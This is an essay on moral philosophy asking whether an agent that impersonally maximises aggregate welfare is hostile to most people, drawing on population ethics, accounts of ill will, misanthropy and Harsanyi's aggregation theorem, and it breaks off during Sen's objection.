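# Does maximising overall welfare require hostility toward most people?

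## What it means to maximise welfare impersonally

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which people ought to maximise overall welfare. Its modern form goes back to the jurist and political reformer Jeremy Bentham. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015), he made secular and systematic a set of ideas that David Hume, Francis Hutcheson, Cesare Beccaria and others had already expressed. Defenders of utilitarianism usually present it as universal goodwill, but an agent who cares only about the overall amount of welfare will sometimes prefer an outcome in which a particular person fares worse, or never exists, because that outcome contains more welfare. It is an open question whether such preferences amount to hostility, and whether they would extend to most people. The argument that they do is a reconstruction with premises from population ethics,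 the theory of value and moral psychology, and it depends heavily on what "welfare", "overall" and "impersonal" mean.

### Welfare and how to add it up

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. In *Population axiology*, Hilary Greaves (2017) treats a person's welfare level as an index of how good or bad a state of affairs is for that person. A tyrant's comfortable retirement is good for the tyrant, even if everyone else thinks it is a bad thing. Philosophers disagree about what welfare consists of (pleasant experience, getting what one wants, or a list of goods such as friendship and knowledge), but overall welfare is calculated the same way whichever of them is right.

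Each number in that arithmetic stands for the welfare in a whole life. A positive number means the life is good for whoever lives it, a negative number means it is bad for them, and zero means it is neither worth living nor not worth living. Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill (2023) warn in *Population Ethics* that such units are a simplification and that nobody can measure welfare this precisely. But the theory does need it to make sense to say that one gain is twice as large as another, and summing welfare across populations of different sizes also requires a definite zero point.

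To get from individual welfare levels to a ranking of outcomes, a utilitarian makes some further assumptions. One is welfarism, the assumption that how individuals fare fully determines which of two possible worlds is better. Bramble, in *Welfarism*, gives two reasons for welfarism's appeal. Many people feel that nothing would matter in a universe without sentient beings, and most things that seem obviously good, such as health or an end to a conflict, seem good mainly because they make lives go better.

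Impartiality means that it makes no difference whose welfare it is. If Ana has 9 units of welfare and Ben has 3, the outcome is as good as if Ana had 3 and Ben had 9. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that one person's good is no more important than another's "from the point of view… of the universe" (quoted in the anthology *Utilitarian Quotes*).

Impartiality does not require adding up welfare, since a rule that ranked outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person would also be impartial. Aggregation is the separate idea that gains and losses to different people go into one sum, so that a large enough gain to some outweighs a loss to others. Bentham (1789) built this into his account of society in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, where he described the community as a "fictitious body" whose interest is just the sum of its members' interests.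 Only the size of a benefit affects the sum. Bramble imagines a choice between benefiting John, who is extremely badly off, and Freddy, who is extremely well off. If both benefits would add the same amount of welfare, a utilitarian of this kind has to call the options equally good. Many people think that is wrong, and some philosophers therefore give extra weight to the worse off.

### Total, average and critical level

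While the same number of people will exist whatever anyone does, it makes no difference whether one ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare or by the average, since the average is the sum divided by a constant. The two come apart once a choice affects how many people there will ever be. Let N be the number of people who ever live, Q their average welfare, and α (alpha) a fixed positive number. The standard formulas for the value of an outcome are then:

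- total view: N × Q
- average view: Q
- critical-level view: N × (Q − α)

On the total view, an outcome is better if the sum of everyone's welfare is greater. A hundred people at level 10 and two hundred people at level 5 are therefore equally good outcomes, since each population has a total of 1,000 units. The average view ranks outcomes by average welfare, so population size doesn't matter in itself. The critical-level view modifies the total view so that an added life improves the outcome only if its welfare exceeds a critical level, α. If α is zero, the two views are the same.

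The views conflict even when comparing two small populations. Outcome A has four people, each with a welfare of 10, while outcome B has ten people, each with a welfare of 6.

| | Outcome A (4 people at 10) | Outcome B (10 people at 6) | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 40 | 60 | B |
| Average view | 10 | 6 | A |
| Critical-level view, α = 2 | 32 | 40 | B |
| Critical-level view, α = 4 | 24 | 20 | A |

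The critical-level view can agree with either of its rivals, depending on α. It deducts α from the welfare of each life, and B has six more lives than A, so raising α lowers B's total faster. The ranking flips at α = 3⅓, where 40 − 4α equals 60 − 10α. The welfare of the people concerned doesn't determine which side of that value α should fall on, so the theorist has to choose. Greaves argues that every choice has a drawback, because with a low α the view accepts most of the total view's trade-offs of quality of life for numbers, and with a high α it counts many worthwhile lives as making the world worse.

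The formulas also show how the value of an outcome changes when one person with welfare w is added and everyone else's welfare stays the same. On the total view, it changes by w. On the critical-level view, it changes by w − α. On the average view, it changes by (w − Q) ÷ (N + 1), so it rises if w is above the existing average and falls if w is below it. Adding a life that is good for the person living it can therefore make an outcome worse on the critical-level and average views.

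Sidgwick saw that a utilitarian must choose between maximising total and average happiness. In *The Methods of Ethics* he held that population ought to grow until total happiness reaches its maximum, which need not be the point where average happiness is greatest. If a population of ten would live at level 10, one of fifteen at level 8 and one of twenty at level 5, the totals would be 100, 120 and 100. On his account fifteen is the right number, even though the average is highest with ten.

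### Good for the world and good for someone

Chappell and colleagues class all three of these views as impersonal. Evaluating an outcome impersonally means judging it by the welfare it contains, not by whom it is good for. In *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, Ralf Bader distinguishes personal good, which is good for somebody, from impersonal good, which makes the world better. An impersonal utilitarian can grant that Ana's happiness is good for Ana, but ranks outcomes by how much her happiness adds to the goodness of the world.

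Maximising welfare impersonally goes further than impartiality, though the two are easy to confuse. An impartial judge takes no account of who is who, so swapping Ana's and Ben's welfare makes no difference to the judgement. Bader points out that such a judge can still care only about what is good for people. An impersonal judge counts an outcome as better even where it is better for nobody.

To see whether that ever happens, we need cases in which the population changes. Suppose that a fifth person, Ruth, could be added to the four people at level 10. She would live on an island the others never hear of, have a welfare of 8, and not affect them. Her existence would raise the total from 40 to 48 but lower the average from 10 to 9.6. On the critical-level view with α at 4, the value would rise from 24 to 28. Impersonal theorists therefore disagree about whether Ruth's existence is an improvement,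 but they all decide by looking at the aggregate.

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. The four gain nothing from Ruth's existence, and many person-affecting theorists deny that existing can be better for Ruth than never existing, because if she never existed, there would be no Ruth to miss out. On their view, adding her makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Jan Narveson gave this position its slogan in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

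One could reply that Ruth's life is good for her, so her existence should count as a benefit to her. If existence can be better for a person than non-existence, somebody who cares only about personal good can accept the total formula, since the formula does not specify which kind of good is being summed. Bader rejects this reply. He argues that "better for Ruth" is a relation between two lives of hers, and in one of the two outcomes she has no life to compare. He also thinks it is not enough that her life is good for her in some non-comparative sense, because a reason to choose one option over another requires one of them to be better. Chappell and colleagues instead challenge the person-affecting view. Most people think it bad to create someone whose life would be unrelenting suffering. To agree, a person-affecting theorist has to count that life as bad for the sufferer without comparing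 it to anything, and then explain why a good life does not count as a benefit in the same way. Chappell and colleagues regard such explanations as notoriously hard to find.

The neutral verdict on Ruth is also hard to fit into a consistent ranking. In *The Welfare Economics of Population*, John Broome (1996) examined whether several theories from welfare economics could accommodate the intuition that creating people is neutral in itself. Greaves retells one of his arguments, which supposes that "neutral" means the world with the extra person is exactly as good as the world without. Then a world with Ruth at level 5 is as good as a world with no Ruth, and so is a world with Ruth at level 100. The two worlds with Ruth must therefore be equally good, which is plainly false.

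Bramble describes a second difficulty with an example of three possible worlds. In the first, Adam has 2 units of welfare and Bill has 1. In the second, Bill has 2 and Cassie has 1. In the third, Cassie has 2 and Adam has 1. If we count only people who exist in both of the worlds being compared, the second is better than the first (Bill gains), the third is better than the second (Cassie gains), and the first is better than the third (Adam gains), so the ranking is circular. An impersonal theorist counts 3 units in each world and ranks them equally.

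Bader escapes these problems by ranking only outcomes with the same number of people and declaring all others non-comparable. That seems a serious drawback. Greaves describes a case in which adding one person would turn everyone else's life from bliss to hell, and it is very hard to believe that neither outcome is worse. According to Chappell and colleagues, most utilitarians reject person-affecting views for such reasons. These objections are strong, but they concern whether person-affecting theorists can produce a workable ranking. They do not show for whose sake an impersonal theorist who holds the total view wants Ruth to exist. If Bader is right about comparisons with non-existence, the reason cannot be that she would otherwise be worse off.

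### Maximising

Greaves observes that any plausible moral theory needs some ranking of outcomes as better and worse, including theories that are nothing like utilitarianism. A maximiser differs in judging options by this ranking alone. On this view, an option is right if no available alternative has a better outcome, or a better expected outcome when the results are uncertain.

Suppose four people have 10 units of welfare each, and someone could take 6 units from one of them and thereby give 3 to each of the others. One person would then have 4 and the other three would have 13, raising the total from 40 to 43. Because the number of people stays the same, the average and critical-level views agree that this is an improvement. A maximiser would make the transfer, even if the net gain were only a tenth of a unit. Someone who counts welfare as one reason among others can agree that 43 is better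 than 40 and still refuse. They may accept a side constraint, which is a limit on what one may do to a person even to bring about a better outcome. Or, if they would be the one to lose, they may claim a prerogative to give their own life more weight than an impartial observer would.

The same gap appears in Ruth's case. The claim that her existence would improve the world means, at most, that there is some moral reason to bring it about. Greaves stresses how weak this claim is, since other reasons may easily override that one and nobody need have a duty to bear children. But an impersonal maximiser, an agent that ranks outcomes only by aggregate welfare regardless of who enjoys it, has no other reasons that could override it. It would count harm to the four existing people only as a deduction from the same aggregate.

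### Benevolence and the complaint against it

Bentham saw maximising welfare as benevolent rather than unfriendly. In his chapter on motives, he ranks goodwill first for its tendency to agree with the principle of utility, because the dictates of utility are those of "the most extensive and enlightened" benevolence. Later utilitarians kept this idea. John Stuart Mill asked the agent to be as impartial between his own happiness and other people's as "a disinterested and benevolent spectator".

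Bentham did notice that benevolence can conflict with itself. Goodwill toward one group may favour an act that goodwill toward another group, with more important interests at stake, rules out. He wrote that the wider benevolence then "repealed" the narrower, and that a man who knowingly followed the narrower could hardly claim to be acting from benevolence at all. In the transfer above, goodwill toward the three people who gain 9 units between them therefore takes precedence over goodwill toward the person who loses 6. Bentham does not discuss whether the agent still has some outweighed goodwill toward the loser afterwards, or none. His account also assumes that there are people on both sides of the conflict. If Ruth never comes to exist, it is far from clear that anyone has gone without benevolence.

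People considered the doctrine dangerous from the start, although for a different reason. In a note of 1822, Bentham recalled that Alexander Wedderburn, a senior law officer of the Crown, had called the principle of utility "a dangerous one". Bentham agreed, saying it was dangerous to any government run for the happiness of one man and his favourites, and to officials like Wedderburn who profited from such a government.

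Modern critics object on behalf of ordinary individuals. Bader argues that an impersonal utilitarian wants happiness to exist because it improves the world, not because it is good for the people who have it. On this view, people matter only as places where welfare can occur. He takes his motto from Jonathan Bennett, who mocked philosophers for deploring not only a person's lack of happiness but also cases where "some happiness lacks a person". The charge is that the utilitarian cares about the amount of welfare but not about the people themselves. Neither Bader nor Bennett accuses the utilitarian of wishing anyone harm, and a lack of concern for people falls short of hostility toward them.

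## What counts as hostility toward a person

The charge that an impersonal maximiser is hostile to people goes beyond the complaint that it does not care about them, so it needs an argument of its own. That argument has four steps:

1. An impersonal maximiser prefers whichever available outcome has the greater aggregate of welfare.
2. For most people, there is an available outcome with a greater aggregate in which they are worse off or do not exist.
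3. To prefer such an outcome is to be hostile to the people who are worse off in it or missing from it.
4. So an impersonal maximiser is hostile to most people.

Premise 1 only repeats the definition of an impersonal maximiser. Premise 2 is a claim about the world whose truth depends on the welfare function and on what anyone could bring about. Most of the philosophical difficulty is in Premise 3, which moves from a preference between outcomes to an attitude toward people.

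Premise 2 is also easier to satisfy than it looks. Suppose Dora, Ed and Faye have 5 units of welfare each, and four other outcomes are available.

| Outcome | Dora | Ed | Faye | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| A | 4 | 7 | 7 | 18 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 |
| D | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

Each of the three people drops to 4 in some outcome with a higher total than the status quo, so premise 2 is true of everyone. But the maximiser would choose D, where everyone gains. If D were impossible, it would choose A, B or C, and only one person in three would lose. Dora has little to fear from an agent that ranks A above the status quo but would never choose A. Premise 2 shows something troubling only if it concerns a single outcome that the maximiser would choose and that is bad for most people.

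### Five attitudes

In the narrowest sense, hostility is ill will, which is wanting a person to fare worse for its own sake. *Aristotle's Rhetoric* defines friendly feeling as wishing someone good things "not for your own sake but for his", and recommends studying enmity through its opposite. Svoboda (2022), in *A Philosophical Defense of Misanthropy*, reserves "hatred" for wishing ill upon others and distinguishes it from intense dislike.

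An impersonal maximiser bears nobody ill will in this sense. If one existing person's welfare rises and nobody else's changes, the result is better on the total, average and critical-level views, so the maximiser welcomes it, whoever the person is. Richard Yetter Chappell writes that if only the welfare of sentient beings is good, the fitting utilitarian agent desires just that. Such an agent does not also want anyone to be miserable. If "hostile" means "bearing ill will", premise 3 is false.

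Indifference is giving a person's welfare no weight. *In Praise of Desire*, by Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder, treats indifference and ill will as separate failings, either of which is enough to make someone blameworthy. They define good will as an intrinsic desire for the right ends, conceived in the right way. For example, they think Huckleberry Finn deserves praise for protecting Jim from the slave-catchers because Huck wants everybody to be treated with respect. If he had only wanted never to hand a friend to the authorities, he would have done the same thing but not deserved praise for it.

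A maximiser isn't indifferent to how Dora fares, since her welfare counts as much as anyone's, but it is indifferent to whether a given unit of welfare goes to Dora or to Ed. Arpaly and Schroeder's account can't settle by itself whether the maximiser wants her welfare in the right way, for her sake or only as part of a sum, because they take no side on which moral theory is correct.

Other attitudes that people call hostile depend less on motive. Overall opposition to a person means preferring, all things considered, an available outcome that is worse for them than some stated baseline. Existence opposition means preferring, all things considered, that the person not exist. Readiness to harm means being disposed to injure someone, or take something from them, if circumstances favour it.

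Existence opposition is easy to mistake for ill will, partly because it resembles hatred as Aristotle describes it. He writes that anger is always directed at individuals, hurts the angry man himself, and seeks to make its victims feel pain. Hatred can be directed at whole classes of people and causes the hater no pain. The hater doesn't mind whether his victims feel anything, and would have them "cease to exist". An agent that calmly preferred a world without some group of people would match much of this description. But Aristotle's hater aims to do harm, whereas a maximiser would keep the same people if aggregate welfare were greater with them.

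### Four cases

Four ordinary cases help separate these attitudes. A triage doctor has one dose of a drug, which can save either one patient who needs all of it or five who each need a fifth. She treats the five. A parent of two children, Ida and Tom, can get only one of them into a good school. An applicant wants a job that a rival also wants. A woman wishes her neighbour had never been born.

| | Ill will | Indifference | Overall opposition | Existence opposition | Readiness to harm |
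|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, toward the untreated patient | No | No | Depends on the baseline | No | No |
| Parent, toward the child left out | No | No | Depends on the baseline | No | No |
| Applicant, toward the rival | Not necessarily | Possibly | Depends on the baseline | No | Only if willing to cheat or use force |
| Woman, toward the neighbour | Often | Often | Disputed, as non-existence may not be worse for him | Yes | Not necessarily |

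Some people would find the doctor callous, particularly if the patient she passes over is the one in front of her. In *Overriding virtue*, Chappell (2019) defends a disposition of this kind. He calls it "abstract benevolence", which means letting the greater good override the natural pull toward people whose needs are more vivid but less serious. A doctor shows it when she walks past a man screaming over a broken wrist to reach a silent patient with internal bleeding. Chappell counts it as an important virtue for imperfect people living now. His defence doesn't fully cover the single-dose case, where the untreated patient needs the drug as badly as any of the five. But even there it is hard to call the doctor hostile, because she would hurry back to treat that patient if she found a second dose.

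If there were a second place, the parent would take it for Tom. The parent acts against Tom's interests only because there are too few places, whereas someone who bore him ill will would be sorry to hear of a second one. A maximiser also passes this test, since educating Tom as well would raise total welfare. But it would pass him over again if a stranger's child stood to gain slightly more, which the parent probably wouldn't do.

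An applicant can hope to get a job, and so hope that a rival does not, without wanting the rival to suffer. Such competition can still look hostile, and Aristotle observes that we feel friendly toward people like ourselves unless they make their living from the same source, in which case it is "potter against potter". John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty*, grants that whoever wins a competitive examination "reaps benefit from the loss of others", but he thinks the winner does nothing illegitimate, because it is better for mankind in general if people pursue their aims undeterred by such losses. He thinks society should step in only against fraud, treachery and force. An applicant who was willing to forge a rival's references would be hostile in a more serious sense.

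The wish about the neighbour, which sounds the most hostile, can have very different causes. The woman may hate him. She may pity him because his life is unbroken agony, in which case her wish comes from benevolence. Or he may practise the trumpet when she wants a quiet evening. In that last case she need not want anything bad to happen to him, but she ranks his whole life below her evenings, and most people would call that hostile even without malice.

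A maximiser would not wish a neighbour with a good life out of existence just to gain a few quiet evenings. If the neighbour's life is worth 8 units to him and reduces everyone else's welfare by a total of 7, an agent who holds the total view prefers that he exist. If the reduction is 9, the agent prefers that he had never existed, although the net gain is only 1 unit. The agent gives his welfare full weight, but would still prefer his nonexistence for any net gain, however small. People who wish someone well do not normally behave like that, even toward mere acquaintances, so premise 3 has some plausibility here. That plausibility depends on the narrow margin, and it weakens if the neighbour's existence would ruin thousands of lives.

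### Worse off than what?

Overall opposition has to be measured against a baseline, and different baselines give different answers in the same case. Suppose Ida and Tom each have a welfare of 10, and the school place would add 6 units to Ida's welfare or 4 to Tom's. The parent gives the place to Ida, so Tom stays at 10.

- If the baseline is Tom's best available outcome, it is 14, and the parent's choice leaves him 4 units short.
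- If the baseline is the status quo, it is 10, and he has lost nothing.
- If the baseline is a fair share and fairness requires tossing a coin, his expected welfare would have been 12, so he ends up 2 units short.

Hostility becomes far too common if it means wanting someone to get less than their best possible outcome. Suppose 100 people are to share 100 units of welfare. Each would do best by getting all 100, so someone who wants them to get 1 unit each counts as hostile to every one of them. This baseline makes Premise 2 almost trivially true, but it also classes anyone who thinks people should share as hostile.

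The status quo fits ordinary talk of harm better. When a maximiser takes 6 units from one of four people to give 3 to each of the others, it opposes only the one who loses. But the status quo may be unjust. The abolition of slavery left slave owners worse off than before, but that alone did not make abolitionists their enemies. The status quo can also be unclear. The triage doctor's untreated patient is alive now but was going to die without the drug, so her decision leaves him worse off than he is today but no worse off than if she had stayed at home. People who do not yet exist have no status quo.

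A fair-share baseline comes closest to what someone who feels wronged has in mind, but it relies on a moral standard that the two sides dispute. If fairness means giving the place to the child who would benefit more, Tom's fair share is 10 and the parent hasn't opposed him. A utilitarian could even define everyone's fair share as whatever they get in the best outcome, and then a maximiser could never oppose anybody. A critic who insists on equal shares has added a principle that the maximiser rejects. Mill's remark that a successful competitor may intercept "a good which they had a reasonable hope of obtaining" suggests another baseline, based on expectation, but the two sides could also disagree about which hopes are reasonable.

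For existing people, the status quo is therefore probably the most useful baseline for testing the argument, because people can measure gains and losses against it without first agreeing on a theory of fairness. With this baseline, facts could refute premise 2. Premise 3 could still be false, because a person can accept that someone must lose and be sorry about it.

### Readiness to harm

Premise 3 is false for anyone who accepts side constraints, even if "hostile" means "ready to harm", because they can prefer an outcome without being ready to harm someone to bring it about. An impersonal maximiser has no such constraints, so it will kill one person to save five if that produces the greatest aggregate welfare of any option.

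Defenders of utilitarianism accept this implication. *The Mere Means Objection*, a chapter of the online textbook Utilitarianism.net, grants that in stylised thought experiments the theory implies that we should kill one person to save five. It begins its reply by noting that using people is often innocent. Asking a stranger for directions uses them as a means, but is compatible with regarding them as valuable in themselves. However, the stranger loses nothing by giving directions, so the example doesn't show that killing a person is compatible with valuing them.

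Premise 3 is probably strongest on this reading. If Ed knows that an agent would kill him whenever the calculation favoured it, he has reason to be on his guard, however sincerely the agent would regret it. But the agent can be dangerous to Ed without being hostile to him, and Ed can reasonably protect himself without deciding that the agent is wicked. Chappell would resist calling the agent hostile. In *Beneficentric Virtue Ethics* he proposes that hostility toward anyone is warranted only if they are ill-willed or unreasonable, and he thinks that an agent whose central virtue is impartial benevolence is neither. He may be right about when people should be hostile to utilitarians, but he has already described this agent as benevolent, and whether an impersonal maximiser is benevolent is the point in dispute.

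### Most of whom?

"Most people" in the conclusion could mean most people who exist or most people who could exist. The second reading would make almost any choice hostile. Each parent can pass on 2²³ different combinations of chromosomes, so one couple could have about 70 trillion genetically distinct children. A couple who choose to have only two choose an outcome that leaves out almost all of them. Any agent that prefers one outcome to another likewise prefers one that leaves out nearly everyone who might have lived. If that were hostility, an impersonal maximiser would be no different in this respect from a couple who want a small family.

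The narrower reading concerns the roughly eight billion people alive today. Smilansky (2013), in *Morally, should we prefer never to have existed?*, gives a reason to think that existence opposition might extend to most of them. The vast majority would not exist if the Holocaust, the First World War and slavery had never happened, since those events affected who met whom and when they had children. Smilansky calls this a "package deal", because a history without the calamity is also a history without oneself. He sees a strong case for preferring that history anyway.

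In *Morally, we should prefer to exist*, Johnson replies that Smilansky moves too quickly from regretting the calamity to regretting one's own existence. On his analysis, something is regrettable only if the closest possible world without it is preferable to the closest world with it, where "closest" means most similar to the actual world. He considers four worlds, which this report applies to Dora, with the Holocaust as the calamity.

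| World | Calamity? | Dora? | Similarity to the actual world | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual world | Yes | Yes | Identical | Third |
| Dora alone is missing | Yes | No | Closest | Worst |
| Calamity and Dora are both missing | No | No | Further away | Second |
| Calamity is missing, Dora exists anyway | No | Yes | Furthest | Best |

The closest world without the calamity also lacks Dora, and it is preferable to the actual world, so the calamity is regrettable. In the closest world without Dora, the calamity still happens. That world is worse than the actual one, so her existence isn't regrettable, even though she would not have existed without the calamity.

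Johnson's distinction matters for premise 3, because preferring a world in which Dora happens not to exist is different from preferring that Dora not exist. A maximiser with the total view will rank the four worlds as Johnson does if the calamity was bad enough and Dora's life adds more welfare than it takes from other people. Smilansky is closer to this position than the titles of the two papers suggest, since he grants that nobody need prefer their own non-existence in itself, only as part of a history without the calamity. Almost everyone who wishes the Holocaust had never happened, utilitarian or not, shares the preference, and they bear no malice toward the people alive today. A past without the calamity is also no longer an available outcome. Premise 2 therefore needs some other support to hold for most existing people.

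Misanthropy is general hostility toward human beings. Svoboda distinguishes four kinds: disliking people, hating them in the sense of wishing them ill, holding them in contempt, and judging that humanity is morally bad. Each must be a general attitude, so a racist who bears ill will toward one group is not thereby a misanthrope, nor is someone who detests a few acquaintances. An impersonal maximiser need not dislike anyone, and it does not wish anyone ill as an end in itself. Svoboda understands contempt as regarding others as worth little in comparison with oneself. The maximiser does not do this, because it counts its own welfare no more heavily than theirs.

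Svoboda defends the judgement that humanity is bad. He rests it partly on an "Asymmetry Thesis", which says that a bad deed weighs more than a good one even when the harm exactly equals the benefit. He argues that this is why we condemn a philanthropist who saves hundreds of lives and commits a few murders. A maximiser does not apply this thesis when ranking outcomes, since a harm of 5 units and a benefit of 5 units cancel out. But defenders of maximising can use Svoboda's argument that somebody can judge humanity to be morally bad and still like other people, respect them and wish them well. He thinks the world would be better if humanity disappeared, yet he rejects hatred and any desire to harm.

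If Svoboda is right, preferring a world without human beings is not in itself ill will toward them. But his misanthrope holds only a belief about humanity's value, and still recognises ordinary moral obligations, including an obligation to help avoid the worst outcomes. An impersonal maximiser that also favoured humanity's disappearance would be bound by such obligations only where keeping them increased aggregate welfare.

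## From goodwill toward each person to the sum of welfare

The best defence of the maximiser starts from the fact that, among existing people, it welcomes any gain to one person that leaves nobody else worse off, and never wants anyone to fare worse unless someone else fares better as a result. Its defenders can go further and argue that consistent goodwill toward each person leads to adding up welfare. The economist John Harsanyi gave a mathematical argument for this in the 1950s, and the philosopher Caspar Hare has since given several that start from what a kind person would prefer.

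### Weights and attitudes

Suppose an agent multiplies each person's welfare by a fixed number, that person's weight, and ranks outcomes by the sum. If Ed's weight is positive, the agent favours any gain to him that leaves nobody else worse off. If his weight is zero, it doesn't care how he fares. If his weight is negative, it prefers him to be worse off, and it will sacrifice other people's welfare to bring that about. If Dora's weight is 1 and Ed's is −1, for example, it would take 2 units of welfare from Dora in order to take 3 from Ed.

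A negative weight therefore represents ill will only in part, because it records what an agent prefers and not why. On the total, average and critical-level views, everyone in a fixed population has the same positive weight. This doesn't explain why a benevolent agent should add up welfare. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, observe that earlier utilitarians, including Mill and Sidgwick, took the summing for granted.

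### Harsanyi's theorem

The argument in Harsanyi's *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955) concerns choices under risk. A lottery, in this sense, is any set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each. Harsanyi assumed that two kinds of ranking obey the axioms of expected utility theory: each person's ranking of lotteries, and the overall ranking. In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give, where the rankings concern what is better for each person and what is better overall, there are four axioms:

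- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if the first is at least as good as the second, and the second as the third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- Independence: adding the same chance of a third lottery to both of two lotteries does not change which is better.
- Continuity: if one lottery is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some mixture of the best and the worst is better than the middle one, and some other mixture is worse.

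A ranking that obeys these axioms can be turned into numbers, called utilities, such that one lottery is better than another exactly when its probability-weighted average utility is higher. A further condition links the individual rankings to the overall one. Its weaker version, Pareto indifference, requires that if two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. Its stronger version, strong Pareto, adds that if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall.

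Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the proof with two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas best and coconuts least. With some numbers filled in, it goes like this:

1. On each person's scale, a coconut scores 0 and a banana scores 1. Suppose an apple is exactly as good for Ann as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut. It then scores 0.6 for her. Suppose that a strawberry scores 0.5 for Bob in the same way. On the overall scale, coconuts for both score 0 and bananas for both score 1.
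2. Now compare two coin tosses. One gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry on heads, and coconuts to both on tails. The other gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. Either way, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut. The two tosses are equally good for each of them, so by Pareto indifference they are equally good overall.
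3. The overall score of each toss is the average of the scores of its two outcomes, and coconuts for both score 0. So the score of "apple for Ann, strawberry for Bob" must equal the score of "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" plus the score of "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob".
4. Let *a* be the overall score of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. For Ann an apple is as good as a 60% chance of a banana, and Bob has a coconut regardless, so "apple for Ann, coconut for Bob" scores 0.6*a*. If *b* is the score of giving Bob the banana and Ann the coconut, then "coconut for Ann, strawberry for Bob" scores 0.5*b*.
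5. An apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob therefore score 0.6*a* + 0.5*b*, which is a weighted sum of their utilities.

The addition comes from the way probabilities combine, and the Pareto condition extends it from chances to people. The condition doesn't have to hold perfectly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that if the overall ranking places two options nearly level whenever every individual is indifferent between them, it is still approximately a weighted sum.

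### The sign of the weights

Steps 2 to 5 use only Pareto indifference, and they do not determine whether *a* and *b* are positive. For example, an observer with *a* = 2 and *b* = −1 scores an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob at 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7. If Bob gets a coconut instead of the strawberry, the score rises to 1.2. With Ann's utility fixed, this observer always prefers Bob to do worse, yet satisfies every condition used so far. Pareto indifference holds because two lotteries that are equally good for both Ann and Bob give each of them the same expected utility, so the observer scores the lotteries equally.

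Harsanyi stated his 1955 theorem with the Pareto indifference condition, so, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note, the weights were "not necessarily positive". He suggested a stronger condition in a footnote. Some later writers have deliberately kept the weaker one. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), a machine learning paper, does so to let the aggregate go against a sociopath's preference between two options when everyone else is indifferent.

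Strong Pareto rules this out. If Bob gets a banana instead of a coconut, and Ann has a coconut in both cases, Bob is better off and nobody is worse off. The score must therefore rise above 0, so *b* is positive. The same argument applies to Ann and *a*.

The sign of a person's weight indicates the observer's attitude toward them only if each person's welfare can vary separately. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) works through this complication in an appendix. Suppose Faye's utility always equals twice Dora's plus twice Ed's. A benevolent observer who ranks outcomes by 2 × Dora + 2 × Ed can write the same ranking as 4 × Dora + 4 × Ed − Faye. Faye now has a negative weight, though the observer bears her no ill will, since her welfare cannot change unless Dora's or Ed's does.

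Harsanyi's proof relied on an assumption of this kind. According to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), the original proof contained a mistake, which led others to produce a variety of proofs. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi assumed one can freely recombine different people's outcomes, but did not make this assumption explicit until 1992. They consider it harmless, because an ethical theory has to cover merely possible situations too.

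The theorem doesn't prove that the maximiser is benevolent, because one of its premises, strong Pareto, is already a principle of goodwill toward everyone. Harsanyi showed that an agent who accepts this principle and ranks lotteries coherently has to trade one person's utility against another's at fixed rates. Such an agent can't consistently wish everyone well in cases without conflict and then refuse to add when interests conflict. The maximiser's willingness to let somebody lose is therefore harder to treat as a sign of hostility, since it follows from principles that many friendly people accept.

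### Equal weights

Strong Pareto allows an observer to count Dora's welfare ten times as heavily as Ed's. Such an observer has goodwill toward both but isn't impartial. Fleurbaey and Mongin call the possibility of unequal weights a weakness from the utilitarian perspective, though they add that some have defended weighted utilitarianism for its own sake.

Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, gets equal weights by adding an axiom of anonymity, which requires treating everybody's utility alike. This axiom makes sense only if different people's utility can be measured in a common unit. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk get the same result from impartiality, the principle that swapping two people's levels of well-being leaves an outcome equally good. Since the overall score is a sum, raising Ann from level 3 to level 8 must then add as much to the score as raising Bob from level 3 to level 8.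 The same holds for any two levels, so the same scale can be used for both people.

An impartial observer can still lack goodwill. An observer who ranked lotteries by *minus* the sum of everyone's utility would be impartial, obey the expected-utility axioms and satisfy Pareto indifference, yet be hostile to every person. Only strong Pareto distinguishes this observer from the utilitarian.

Harsanyi also reached equal weights through his impartial-observer theorem, in which the better prospect is the one a rational and sympathetic observer would prefer if they had an equal chance of taking anyone's place. Someone with an even chance of being Dora or Ed would expect 4 units from an outcome where both have 4, and 5 from an outcome where one has 10 and the other has nothing. An observer who cares only about expected welfare will choose the unequal outcome.

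### Utility and welfare

The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities describe how people rank lotteries, and he saw no reason to think that they also measure welfare, or how well people's lives go. Suppose that someone's utility is the square root of their welfare. Under the theorem, we would then add up the square roots, so two people at level 5 (a total of about 4.5) would rank above one at 10 and one at 0 (about 3.2). This ranking is prioritarian rather than utilitarian, because it gives extra weight to gains for the worse off.

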